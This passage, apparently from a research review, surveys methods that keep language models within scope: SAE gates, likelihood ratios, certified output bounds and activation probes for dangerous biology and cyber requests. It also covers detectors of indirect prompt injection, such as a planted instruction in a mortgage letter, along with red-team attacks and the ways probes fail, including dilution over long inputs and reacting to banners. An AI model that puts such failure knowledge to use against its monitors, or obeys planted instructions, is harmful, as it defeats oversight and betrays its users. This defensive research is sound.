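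They then tested whether steps between layers add information beyond the features themselves. Instead of probabilities, they used a checklist of every feature, every pair across two layers, or every chain across three layers that occurred in the permitted texts, and scored each new text by its overlap with the list. Over 12 combinations of permitted and unwanted text, the mean AUROC was 0.84 for single features, 0.92 for pairs and 0.91 for chains of three.

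FPR@95 improved less, from 45% with single features to 39% with pairs. Some of the gain may come from combining features rather than from following them through the model, because a pair is more specific than a single feature whichever layers the two come from. Counting pairs within one layer would help separate these explanations.

More complex models of the sequence didn't help. On AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, the transition probabilities had a mean AUROC of 0.919, compared with 0.910 for a recurrent neural network that could draw on all earlier layers. Another sequence model scored 0.912 with SAE features but only 0.753 with the 32 strongest entries of each raw hidden state. This supports using SAEs for this kind of gate, but keeping only the strongest entries discards most of the information that a distance gate or a linear probe would use.

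### Results on far and near requests

The table gives FPR@95 as a percentage, where lower is better. It compares the SAE gate with a likelihood ratio, an output-level method that also learns only from permitted text and is explained below. The AG News figures are averages over four tests, each with a different category in scope.

| In scope | Out of scope | SAE gate, 2B | SAE gate, 9B | Likelihood ratio, 2B | Likelihood ratio, 9B |
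|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Sentences from film reviews (SST-2) | 11 | 7 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (MNLI) | 20 | 16 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Newsgroup posts | Sentence pairs (RTE) | 3 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Newsgroup posts | Full film reviews (IMDB) | 62 | 34 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| One AG News category | The other three categories | 36 | 47 | 73 | 75 |
| 13 kinds of assistant request (ROSTD) | Other requests | 18 | 21 | 17 | 26 |
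| Five intents from SNIPS | Weather and restaurant bookings | 15 | 32 | 15 | 9 |
| 150 intents from CLINC150 | Requests that match none of them | 83 | 48 | 56 | 64 |

The likelihood ratio did clearly better than the SAE gate on the first four rows, which are far out-of-scope tests. The SAE gate did worst on full film reviews. These are closer in length to newsgroup posts than single sentences are, so differences in length may have made the other far tests easier. On the news categories, the SAE gate did much better than the likelihood ratio.

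At this threshold, even the better near results would be a problem for a company. On SNIPS, the 2B gate wrongly rejected 15% of valid requests. If 95% of 10,000 requests were valid, it would reject 475 out-of-scope requests and about 1,450 valid ones. *Domain Restriction via SAE Multi-Layer Transitions*, the conference page for the same work, suggests rerouting flagged requests instead of refusing them, which would make mistakes less harmful.

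Some apparent errors reflect overlapping categories. A gate trained on business news accepted an article about computer maker Gateway's quarterly loss, although AG News classifies the article as science and technology. Shaheen and Mendelson examined the steps behind such decisions and found features for acquisitions leading to features for financial data. They conclude that the gate responds to a text's subject rather than its superficial traits.

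The explanations are weaker evidence than they appear. Shaheen and Mendelson wanted to explain these articles' low scores, but they selected the pairs with the highest −ln *p*, which are the least typical steps and raise the score. Some feature labels were also wrong for the text. In an article about Microsoft's messaging software, one selected feature had a label about electron interactions and superconductivity.

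### The failure on 150 intents

On CLINC150, the 2B gate had an AUROC of 0.74, and a threshold that caught 95% of out-of-scope requests made it reject 83% of valid ones. Shaheen and Mendelson attribute this to SAE features that are coarser than the intents. Many intents then activate the same abstract features and follow similar paths through the layers, so the gate has no clear boundary. The 9B gate had an AUROC of 0.84 and rejected 48% of valid requests when it caught 95% of out-of-scope ones. They infer that a larger model reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

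How broad the permitted set is may matter more than how finely it is divided into intents. Because all 150 intents are in scope, the gate only has to recognise requests that none of them covers, not tell the intents apart. But it learns familiar steps from subjects that range from banking to mechanical instructions, which leaves few steps unfamiliar. SCOPE's distance gate rejected 92% of CLINC150's banking requests when only the dataset's travel requests were in scope. The two gates used different models and methods, but this result suggests that a narrower scope would be easier to enforce.

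The 9B result is also inconclusive. Both models' SAEs had about 16,000 features, so the improvement cannot come from having more features, although the 9B model's features may be more useful. The 9B gate also did worse than the 2B gate on AG News, ROSTD and SNIPS. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest testing larger SAEs, which would test their explanation more directly.

Hidden states seem to become more useful for this purpose as models grow. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested two gates that learn only from unlabelled permitted examples. One measures a hidden state's Mahalanobis distance from the overall average. The other, ReSCOPED, trains a small diffusion model to estimate how typical a hidden state is of its immediate surroundings. On language tests that included CLINC150,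 both gates improved as the Qwen3 model grew from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the difference between them almost disappeared. ReSCOPED added 5.4 milliseconds per request on the largest model. If larger models reliably separate permitted requests from others, the 9B gate's poor results on some tests may come from reducing each layer to ten features.

Labelling the permitted examples by intent can also help. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested an older distance-based method that used these labels. Its AUROC on CLINC150 was 0.98 and its FPR@95 was 9%, compared with 0.92 and 38% for their best method without labels. Labels let a gate compare a request with the nearest intent rather than with the average of all 150. A company that already sorts customer questions by type could supply the labels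 without collecting any out-of-scope requests.

### A boundary around 20 examples

Pan (2026), in *Conversational Context Classification*, used far fewer permitted examples. An ordinary support vector machine (SVM) separates two labelled groups, while a one-class SVM draws a boundary around most of a single group. Its score for a new hidden state *h* is

*s*(*h*) = Σ *a*ᵢ*K*(*h*ᵢ, *h*) − *ρ*.

Here *K* measures the similarity between *h* and training example *h*ᵢ, the weights *a*ᵢ come from training, and *ρ* sets the boundary. A negative score means the request lies outside the boundary. A separate setting limits the fraction of training examples that may lie outside it. With 20 examples and a limit of 5%, the boundary may exclude at most one.

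Pan fitted a separate one-class SVM to each layer of Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2.5 3B, using 20 training texts on the permitted subjects, machine learning and AI safety. Pan then chose the threshold using ten in-scope and ten out-of-scope questions, and tested the gate on another ten of each. For example, a question about the components of an LSTM, a type of neural network, was in scope, and a request for a margarita recipe was out of scope.

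Several layers gave very good results on both models, but performance varied with the layer. Pan concludes that developers should choose the layer for their own subject, and doesn't recommend one for every case.

The test is too small to establish how well the gate works. A gate that catches 80% of out-of-scope questions on average has an 11% chance of catching all ten in the test. Llama 3.2 3B has 28 layers, so at least one of them could easily get a perfect result by luck. A question about ordinary programming would be a harder test than one about a margarita recipe, which is very far from machine learning. Pan also used rejected examples to set the threshold, so the method still relies partly on them. SCOPE's conformal calibration could set the threshold from valid requests alone, but 20 of them would give only a loose bound.

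### Switching off neurons until the answer changes

A model fine-tuned for a company's field offers another signal. *Polysemantic Dropout* (Gupta, Kaur and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that such a model stores knowledge of its field redundantly, across many neurons. Its answers to in-scope questions should therefore survive more damage to the model than its answers to other questions.

The gate generates an answer, then switches off the most active neurons in one layer, five at a time up to 30, and generates the answer again after each step. A separate model, GPT-4o, judges whether the meaning has changed. The dropout tolerance is the share of neurons that must be switched off to change the answer's meaning, and a low tolerance suggests an out-of-scope question. The gate repeats the process at layers 7, 15 and 22.

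To turn this into a decision, Gupta and colleagues compare the question's score at each layer, which is 1 minus its tolerance, with the scores of *n* valid calibration questions:

*p* = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1) / (*n* + 1).

The gate then doubles the average of the three *p*-values and rejects the question if the result is below a chosen limit *ε*. For example, *p*-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 average 0.02, which doubles to 0.04, so the gate rejects the question if *ε* is 0.05. The doubling keeps the probability of rejecting a valid question below *ε* even if the three layers tend to make the same mistakes.

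Gupta and colleagues tested two medical versions of Llama 2, EYE-LLaMA for ophthalmology and MentaLLaMA for mental health. The AUROC was 0.83 for EYE-LLaMA and 0.95 for MentaLLaMA when the out-of-scope questions were about COVID-19, and 0.91 and 0.96 when they were exam questions from other branches of medicine. These results are encouraging because the in-scope and out-of-scope subjects are fairly close. The rate of mistaken rejections stayed within the limit for EYE-LLaMA but sometimes exceeded it for MentaLLaMA at high values of *ε*.

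Question format may explain part of the success. Multiple-choice questions made up 41% of the questions whose answers changed most easily, but 10% of those whose answers changed only after Gupta and colleagues raised the limit to 50 neurons. All the medical exam questions were multiple choice, so the gate could reject some of them for their format rather than their subject.

One of the reported gains is also hard to explain. For EYE-LLaMA at layer 7, converting the scores to *p*-values raised the AUROC on COVID-19 questions from 0.53 to 0.77. AUROC depends only on the scores' order, which the conversion preserves apart from ties, so the two calculations must differ in some other way, perhaps in how they treat answers that never changed.

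The method also takes a lot of compute, since a single question can require generating and judging more than a dozen extra answers. It is unlikely to suit a general model that has only a system prompt to define its job, because there is no reason to expect such a model to be more robust on its assigned topic, such as bookings, than on an unrelated one, such as biology.

### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

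Zhang and colleagues' method also uses a fine-tuned model, but it reads only the probabilities that the model assigns to text. They divide the probability that the original model gives a text *x* by the probability from the version fine-tuned on permitted text:

*S*(*x*) = *p*_base(*x*) / *p*_tuned(*x*).

A high ratio of the base model's probability to the fine-tuned model's suggests that the text is out of scope. For example, suppose a ten-token request about loans has a probability of 0.1 per token under the base model and 0.2 under a version fine-tuned on banking questions. The ratio is (0.1/0.2)^10, or about 0.001. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of a ten-token request for a poem from 0.1 to 0.08 per token, the ratio is about 9.3.

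Dividing by the fine-tuned probability removes much of the effect of length and common wording. The fine-tuned probability alone can be badly misleading, because short texts have higher probabilities than long ones regardless of subject. With newsgroup posts in scope and short sentences from film reviews out of scope, the fine-tuned probability alone gave Llama-2 7B an AUROC of 0.008, meaning that it ranked almost every pair of in-scope and out-of-scope texts in the wrong order. The ratio raised the AUROC to 1.000.

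On near requests, the likelihood ratio's AUROC was 0.99 for both ROSTD and SNIPS and 0.92 for CLINC150. Shaheen and Mendelson got lower scores when they applied the same method to Gemma 2, such as 0.87 on CLINC150 with the 2B version. The model and fine-tuning procedure may explain the difference, so their comparison probably understates how well the ratio can perform.

The ratio can fail on short questions, which contain little text to compare. Zhang and colleagues tested MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned on mathematics, using competition problems as in-scope requests and general yes-or-no questions as out-of-scope ones. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.13. They therefore let the model answer and calculated the ratio for the answer given the question, which raised the AUROC to 0.75. When asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, for example, MetaMath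 did a needless calculation and answered 30.

But the best version of the ratio depends on the model. For a legal chatbot tested on the same yes-or-no questions, the ratio for the answer given the question had an AUROC of 0.13, while the ratio for the answer alone had 0.89. A company would need some out-of-scope questions to find out which version works best, which reduces the advantage of training without them. The company would also have to generate an answer before deciding whether to show it.

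### Bounding what the system can write

None of these gates limits what a determined user can make the system write. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, provide such a limit with a method called VALID. It combines a capable general model *L* with a small guide model *G*, which learns to write only from text in the permitted domain. The general model proposes a reply *y* to the prompt *x*, and the system accepts it if

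log₂(*L*(*y* | *x*) / *G*(*y*)) ≤ *kN*,

where *N* is the length of the reply in tokens and *k* is a chosen limit. If the reply fails, the system can try again, up to *T* times in total, and then declines to answer.

The guarantee follows from this rule. The system can output *y* only if *L*(*y* | *x*) is at most 2^(*kN*)*G*(*y*), and it has at most *T* chances to do so. The probability that it outputs *y* is therefore at most

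2^(*kN*) · *T* · *G*(*y*).

The guide never reads the prompt, so this bound holds for every prompt, including attacks not yet invented. Suppose *k* is 2, *T* is 1 and a reply has 20 tokens. If the guide gives an off-topic reply an average probability of 0.01 per token, the bound is (4 · 0.01)^20, or about 10^−28. For a permitted reply at 0.3 per token, the bound is about 38, which imposes no restriction because probabilities can't exceed 1.

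Emde and colleagues tested VALID on medical questions with Llama-3 8B and a guide of 184 million parameters. They trained the guide on about 200,000 question-answer pairs and chose settings that kept the bound below 10^−5 for every reply in a test collection of non-medical answers. With these settings, the system rejected 15% of valid medical replies. The score on PubMedQA, a medical benchmark, fell from 73.4% to 66.7%, and with a bound of 10^−10 it fell to 47.7%.

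The bound applies to each exact reply, not to off-topic replies as a whole. A service that handles ten requests a second receives about 315 million a year. With a bound of 10^−9, a particular forbidden reply would appear at most 0.3 times a year on average, even if every user tried to produce it. But a thousand different wordings of that reply could together appear up to 300 times a year. Emde and colleagues verify the bound only for their test collection, since nobody can list every forbidden reply.

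Conformal calibration limits how often a gate rejects permitted requests, while VALID limits the probability of particular off-topic replies under any prompt but not the rate of mistaken refusals. The SAE gate, the one-class SVM and the likelihood ratio have neither guarantee by themselves, but a developer could add conformal calibration to any of them.

VALID's guide rates a reply without using the prompt, which also creates a weakness. If a tax assistant's guide rates "Once a year" as a normal reply, the system may accept it as an answer to how often someone should shower. Emde and colleagues suggest training the general model to repeat the subject in its answers, so that the text the guide rates would include the word "shower".

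## Biology questions and dangerous biology: probes at AI companies

A gate trained only on permitted requests suits a company that can describe its own job but not everything outside it. Companies that sell general assistants can instead describe what they want to decline, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons. These requests share much of their vocabulary with ordinary biology, so many permitted requests closely resemble forbidden ones. A gate that misses a dangerous request could contribute to a catastrophe, but an overly strict one turns away students and doctors.

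Like the probes that Zou and colleagues compared with rerouting, the probes that AI companies have described score individual tokens rather than whole requests.

### From token scores to one decision

A token-level probe gives each token *t* a score *z*ₜ based on its hidden state *h*ₜ, and a positive score counts towards harm. A conversation may have thousands of these scores, and the system has to combine them before comparing the result with a threshold.

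Suppose a parent writes "My son's quiz asks which river gave Ebola its name", and a probe gives "Ebola" a score of 6 and each of the other nine words −2. The table shows four ways of combining these scores.

| Method | Weight of each word | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | Equal | −1.2 |
| Maximum | Only the highest score counts | 6 |
| Softmax weighting | Proportional to e^*z*ₜ | 5.98 |
| Attention | Proportional to e^(*u* · *h*ₜ), where training sets *u* | −0.4, if "quiz" gets 60% of the weight and "Ebola" 20% |

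With a threshold of 0, the maximum and softmax weighting would block the question. The mean would let it through, but it can miss a short unwanted passage in a long conversation, as the IBM team's probe can. Averaging over a sliding window of tokens is a compromise. If "Ebola" had 15 neighbours that each scored −2, the window's average would be (6 − 30)/16 = −1.5. The neighbours' scores may be higher than this, because later tokens' hidden states depend on earlier tokens.

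### High-stakes conversations

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on a much broader task, detecting conversations in which a model's reply could have serious consequences, such as those about medical treatment or investments. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the probes read one middle layer of Llama-3.3 70B. The mean, softmax weighting and attention worked best, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

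The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 on six datasets unlike the training data. This is comparable to prompted or fine-tuned language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, but the probes use about a millionth of the computation because they reuse the monitored model's hidden states.

The probes are less usable than their AUROC suggests. At a threshold that flagged 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones, and the best language model caught 55%. If 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of those 100, along with 99 low-stakes conversations. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend probes as a first filter. When a fine-tuned Llama-3.1 8B checked only the 40% of conversations with the most uncertain probe scores, the combination did as well as running that model on every conversation.

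A single word could cause the probe to make an error even with attention weighting. The probe flagged a question from someone who had gone to collect a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but not the same question without the word "emergency". As few as 32 examples from the setting where the probe was used raised its AUROC.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, were separate language models that checked Claude's inputs and outputs. Their training examples followed a "constitution", a list of rules about allowed and forbidden content. They increased computation by about 24%, and the refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.38%. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that puts a linear probe in front of a language-model classifier.

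Training the probe is difficult because each label describes a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token before the rest exists. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. An ordinary loss would push the predicted probability of harm towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues average the scores over windows of 16 tokens and weight the loss at each window by e^*z̄*ₜ, where *z̄*ₜ is the window's average. A window that scores 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −3, so the probe can score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty, even if the exchange later turns harmful. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange still adds a lot to the loss.

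The probe was tested on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people who try to break safeguards so that a company can fix them. It did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and better than one a third the size. But it flagged harmless scientific requests more often, the error that matters most for biology.

This is one reason to combine the two. Another is that their errors overlap less than those of two language-model classifiers, so averaging their scores worked much better than using either alone. In the final system the probe, which reads every layer of Claude, screens all traffic. If its score passes a threshold, the classifier reads the exchange as well, and the decision rests on

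0.55 · *z*(probe) + 0.45 · *z*(classifier).

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic as a shadow deployment, a trial alongside the real service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of requests to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% for refusal. The probe alone, at the same threshold, would have flagged every escalated request, about 110 times as many.

The table compares the system with its predecessors. The "first design" is Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation of the 2025 approach. A serious vulnerability is an attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

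| System | Cost relative to first design | Ordinary traffic refused | Serious vulnerabilities per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First design | 100% | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads both sides of the exchange | 150% | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The clearest gain is the saving in computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on every layer of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter model needs about 8 billion. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the computation for Claude Opus 4.

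The other gains are less certain. Anthropic reports an 87% drop in refusals, but this is relative to the published refusal rate of 0.38%. The drop is about a third relative to the first design in the table, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The robustness figure is based on a single vulnerability found in 198,000 attempts. At the rate of the system in the row above, that many attempts would find 1.7 on average, so finding one is weak evidence of an improvement.

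The remaining refusals may also affect mostly biologists. If one request in 200 were about biology and all the refusals were among those requests, a refusal rate of 0.05% across all traffic would be a rate of 10% for biology requests.

### Google's probes and very long inputs

Google DeepMind's published probes are designed to detect cyberattack requests, which also resemble ordinary professional work. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained the probes on the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash and found that long inputs were the hardest to handle. Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and the harmless long prompts in their tests averaged over 900,000 tokens.

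The table gives percentages. Except for the prompted language model in the last row, all the classifiers trained only on short inputs.

| Classifier | Harmless security questions flagged | Long harmless inputs flagged | Long harmful inputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 11.4 | 0.5 | 99.1 |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 16.8 | 13.6 | 1.7 |
| Attention probe | 10.1 | 0.0 | 87.9 |
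| Attention within short windows, then the maximum | 6.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 14.1 | 0.7 | 6.1 |

Attention dilutes a short harmful request in a long input much as the mean does, because hundreds of thousands of small weights can add up to more than a few large ones. Taking the maximum avoids this dilution, but makes false alarms more likely as inputs get longer. If each token had a one-in-a-million chance of a false spike, an input of 900,000 tokens would have a 59% chance of containing at least one.

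The fourth design avoids most errors of both kinds by using attention only within windows of ten tokens and then taking the highest window score. An ordinary attention probe trained on long inputs worked about as well, flagging 1.2% of harmless inputs and missing 1.3% of harmful ones, but training it took 22 times as much compute.

Kramár and colleagues also combined their chosen probe with a language model, whose classification is used only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash on 8% of requests gave a lower error than either classifier alone, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model. Alone, it flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests in the tests, so it also benefits from a second check. Google has since put probes based on this work into its public Gemini products, but Kramár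 and colleagues don't report a refusal rate for live traffic.

### Alarming words in harmless requests

*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) argues that probes like Anthropic's depend too much on a few words. To test this, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4 write harmless requests around 64 terms associated with biological weapons, in settings such as crossword clues, translations and typo corrections. They kept the 448 requests that a second model rated as clearly innocent. Every probe had a lower AUROC on this set than on the main tests. In a similar case, a probe like Anthropic's flagged a novelist who suggested "Neo-Ebola" when asking for names for a fictional disease.

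He and colleagues blame the way training combines the scores. Anthropic's loss gives most weight to the highest-scoring windows, so one striking passage can dominate. Their alternative, SC-TopK, averages the *K* highest windows and applies the loss to that average:

*z* = (1/*K*) Σ *z̄*ₜ, over the *K* highest windows, with *K* = 8.

The first training term averages the eight highest window scores in an exchange, and this average should be high for harmful exchanges and low for harmless ones. A second term penalises large differences between window scores in harmless exchanges. Both terms apply only in training, so they don't change how the finished probe runs.

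They tested the method on Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. One biology test contained 7,000 red-team exchanges and 11,000 harmless conversations from WildChat. Another, Bio-Conv, contained biology conversations, some of which broke the rules. A chemistry test contained 895 red-team attacks and 3,127 harmless texts. The rival methods included the mean, softmax weighting, attention, the designs from Anthropic and Google, and a fine-tuned language-model classifier.

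With 1% of harmless exchanges flagged, SC-TopK raised the detection rate on the biology tests by 35.55%, which seems to mean percentage points. On Llama-3.1 8B, the AUROC rose only from 97.4% with Anthropic's method to 98.2% with SC-TopK. He et al. therefore prefer log-space AUROC, which is roughly the average detection rate as the share of harmless exchanges flagged goes from 0.1% to 10%, with each tenfold step counting equally. By this measure, SC-TopK and the fine-tuned classifier both scored 82%, and Anthropic's method scored 65%.

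Google's design handled long inputs well, but on Bio-Conv with Llama-3.1 8B it scored only 20%, compared with 68% for SC-TopK. The best way of combining scores for one kind of traffic may not be the best for another.

### Is the combination at fault, or the training data?

He and colleagues' claim has good support on the biology tests, where the way training combines scores clearly matters. When they kept the data fixed and changed only the loss, averaging eight windows raised log-space AUROC by 12 to 17 points across the three models, and the penalty added another 2 to 3. On chemistry, averaging eight windows gained only 1 to 2 points. What the probe reads mattered more there, since reading the output of the model's feed-forward networks instead of its hidden states gained 7 to 12 points.

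It is less clear that the gains come from reducing the influence of isolated words. The windows overlap, and the formula doesn't require the eight highest-scoring ones to come from different parts of the text. A single word appears in 16 consecutive windows, so all eight may contain it.

The chemistry results allow a more direct check because they use the same harmful exchanges with different harmless ones. The table gives log-space AUROC on Llama-3.1 8B as a percentage.

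| Method | Everyday requests | Chemistry requests | Science exam questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 56 | 31 | 75 |
| Softmax weighting | 84 | 66 | 78 |
| Anthropic's method | 84 | 64 | 99.8 |
| SC-TopK | 88 | 68 | 99.9 |

The everyday and chemistry requests both come from WildChat, so the drop of about 20 points in the last two rows is good evidence that chemistry content itself causes false alarms. SC-TopK improves both columns by about four points on this model, which leaves the drop unchanged, and it shrinks the drop by only two to four points on the other two models. The mean, which a single word can influence least, does worst on chemistry requests. Exam questions are full of chemical terms but cause the two window-based methods little trouble, probably because their format makes them easy to recognize.

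The training data must be part of the reason performance dropped on the 448 requests with alarming words. The fine-tuned classifier doesn't combine token scores, yet its performance dropped about as much as the probes' did. If such words appear mostly in harmful training examples, any classifier can learn to rely on them. On these requests, SC-TopK beat Anthropic's method by 1.5 points on Llama and 2.7 on Qwen3, but another method beat SC-TopK on both models.

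He and colleagues point out that Anthropic's training data already contained many harmless scientific exchanges, and that false alarms persisted. Those data were insufficient, but better data might still help. None of their experiments varied the harmless examples while keeping the loss the same.

No rule about agreement between windows would remove all the false alarms. Most of the probes flagged people who asked for strategy advice for Plague Inc., a game in which the player spreads a disease. The whole conversation is about infecting people, and it is harmless only because it concerns a game.

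More precise labels might help in other cases. When one label covers a whole harmful conversation, training can associate even the biological terms in its harmless passages with harm. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (November 2026) instead labels chunks of each conversation. Its probe also uses a small recurrent network, rather than a fixed rule, to combine scores, and the network learns what to carry forward from one token to the next.

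### Redrawing the boundary around biology

How much biology a company blocks can greatly affect its model's performance. Anthropic launched a later model, Claude Fable 5, in 2026 with safeguards that blocked almost all biology and sent flagged requests to a less capable model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93% to 56%.

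In August, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, used them to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that this reduced biology-related diversions by about 85%. The result suggests that better rules and examples can remove many false alarms, but part of the reduction reflects a decision to allow more, since Anthropic had deliberately made the first boundary too wide. The result also doesn't directly test probes, because Anthropic describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems and doesn't say whether a probe screens requests first.

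Fable 5 still diverts requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, which rules out using it for much professional research. A more accurate text classifier may not be enough to fix this, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker could send the same request. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen it protects against. For such cases, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a verification programme through which life scientists apply for access to advanced capabilities. The decision then depends partly on who is asking, which the model's hidden states can't reliably reveal from the request.

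## Detecting that a model has been drawn to another task

An instruction can be on a permitted topic and still be unwelcome because of where it came from. Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant to summarise a letter about a mortgage, and one sentence in the letter tells the assistant to list the customer's other accounts. A gate that checks topics would let the letter through because all of it is about banking, but the customer asked only for a summary. Security researchers call such planted text an indirect prompt injection, because it reaches the model through a document, web page or email.

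*Get my drift?* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2024) uses the term task drift for cases where a model departs from the user's instruction because of something in external text. This includes drift caused by harmless instructions, since a document should supply information and never commands. A detector therefore has to recognize that the model has taken on a task it didn't have before it read the document, but it doesn't have to judge whether the instruction is dangerous or off topic.

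### Comparing hidden states before and after a document

Abdelnabi and colleagues' method, TaskTracker, reads the model's hidden states twice, first with only the user's instruction and then with the instruction and the document together. Both times, a surrounding prompt asks the model to list the requests it is about to carry out, and TaskTracker records the hidden state of the last token before the model writes anything. The difference at a given layer is

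Δ = *h*(instruction and document) − *h*(instruction).

A linear probe then classifies Δ as clean or poisoned, where a poisoned document is one with an added instruction.

The subtraction matters because the same task can be legitimate in one conversation and not in another. A hidden state that represents translating is normal if the user asked for a translation, but not if the user asked for a summary. The probe's score for the difference is

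*w* · Δ + *b* = *w* · *h*(instruction and document) − *w* · *h*(instruction) + *b*,

so it measures how far the document moved the model along *w*, whatever the starting point.

Suppose a hidden state has only three numbers, which represent the user's task, the document's subject and any added instruction. Before the model reads the mortgage letter, its state is (4, 0, 0). Afterwards it is (4, 3, 0) if the letter is clean and (4, 3, 2) if it is poisoned, so the differences are (0, 3, 0) and (0, 3, 2). Subtraction removes the user's task but not the document's subject, which the model hadn't seen before it read the letter. In the training data, each clean example has a poisoned counterpart with the same user instruction and paragraph, so the subject can't help the probe tell them apart. Real hidden states don't divide this neatly, and Abdelnabi and colleagues say it is still unclear what the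 differences capture.

Their second detector learns its own measure of distance. A small network turns the hidden states from several layers into 1,024 numbers, and its training loss is

max(0, *d*(before, clean) − *d*(before, poisoned) + 0.3),

where *d* is the squared distance between two of the network's outputs. On Llama-3 8B, clean documents had an average distance of 0.20 in one test and poisoned ones 1.30. A triplet with those distances gives 0.20 − 1.30 + 0.3 = −0.8, so its loss is zero. The distance starts to rise when the model reaches the added instruction, which could help a developer locate it.

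### Instructions unlike those in training

The training data contained 418,110 clean examples and as many poisoned ones. Abdelnabi and colleagues made the poisoned examples by inserting ordinary instructions, trivia questions and language tasks at the beginning, middle or end of paragraphs from SQuAD, a question-answering collection. The test set had 31,134 examples of each kind. Its inserted instructions included programming tasks, harmful requests and prompts designed to defeat safety training, none of which appeared in training. The table gives AUROC on this test set.

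| Model | Linear probe, first layer | Linear probe, best layer shown | Learned distance, best layers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 3.8B | 0.724 | 0.998 | 0.993 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.701 | 0.999 | 0.994 |
| Llama-3 8B | 0.738 | 0.994 | 0.987 |
| Phi-3 14B | 0.616 | 0.996 | – |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.829 | 0.999 | 0.983 |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.668 | 0.994 | 0.987 |

The linear probe did slightly better than the learned distance on every model with results for both, so a linear boundary is enough to separate these differences into clean and poisoned. Document length is unlikely to explain the scores, because the clean test documents came from a collection with longer texts than most of the poisoned ones. A probe that flagged longer documents would have done badly.

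For Phi-3 14B, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.934 on a harder private dataset with long documents, other languages and subtle wording. A commercial text classifier trained on similar data scored 0.959. Retraining the probe on such data raised its AUROC to 0.989, so the probe also benefits from training examples that resemble the inputs it will classify.

To separate task from topic, Abdelnabi and colleagues made the added instruction a second question about the same paragraph. Their probe on Phi-3 3.8B had an AUROC of 0.999 at three of the five layers they tested. All five scores are identical to those they report for a separate test with translation tasks, so one set may be a copying error. But the result is supported by a related test, which compared the same documents with the added question to clean ones that contained the question as ordinary prose, introduced by words such as "you may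 be wondering". The AUROC was 0.997 at layer 23 but only 0.577 at layer 7. The deeper layers therefore distinguish a question addressed to the model from one that the text only mentions.

In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) extended this work to agents, which take several steps and read the results of tools such as email search. They used AgentDojo, a simulation of banking, office, Slack and travel applications. They applied linear probes to the hidden state just before each reply, without subtracting an earlier state, to predict whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction.

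The probes had AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 across eight open models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, when tested on applications, attacks and system prompts that were not in the training data. These scores are slightly inflated because Dong and colleagues chose which layer to probe in each model by its test result. On Qwen3 8B, 256 training examples were enough for an AUROC of 0.909, far fewer than Abdelnabi and colleagues used.

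### When the probe reacts to something else

A probe can get a high AUROC for detecting malicious instructions by responding mainly to the banner that contains them. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe to recognise malicious banners in screenshots from recorded web-browsing tasks. It separated attacked screenshots from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.998. When they replaced the banner's text with meaningless characters, the probe could not tell these banners from the real ones (AUROC 0.489, where 0.5 is chance). It was somewhat better at separating the attacks from banners with harmless instructions (0.718). The test covered one model and 20 browsing tasks.

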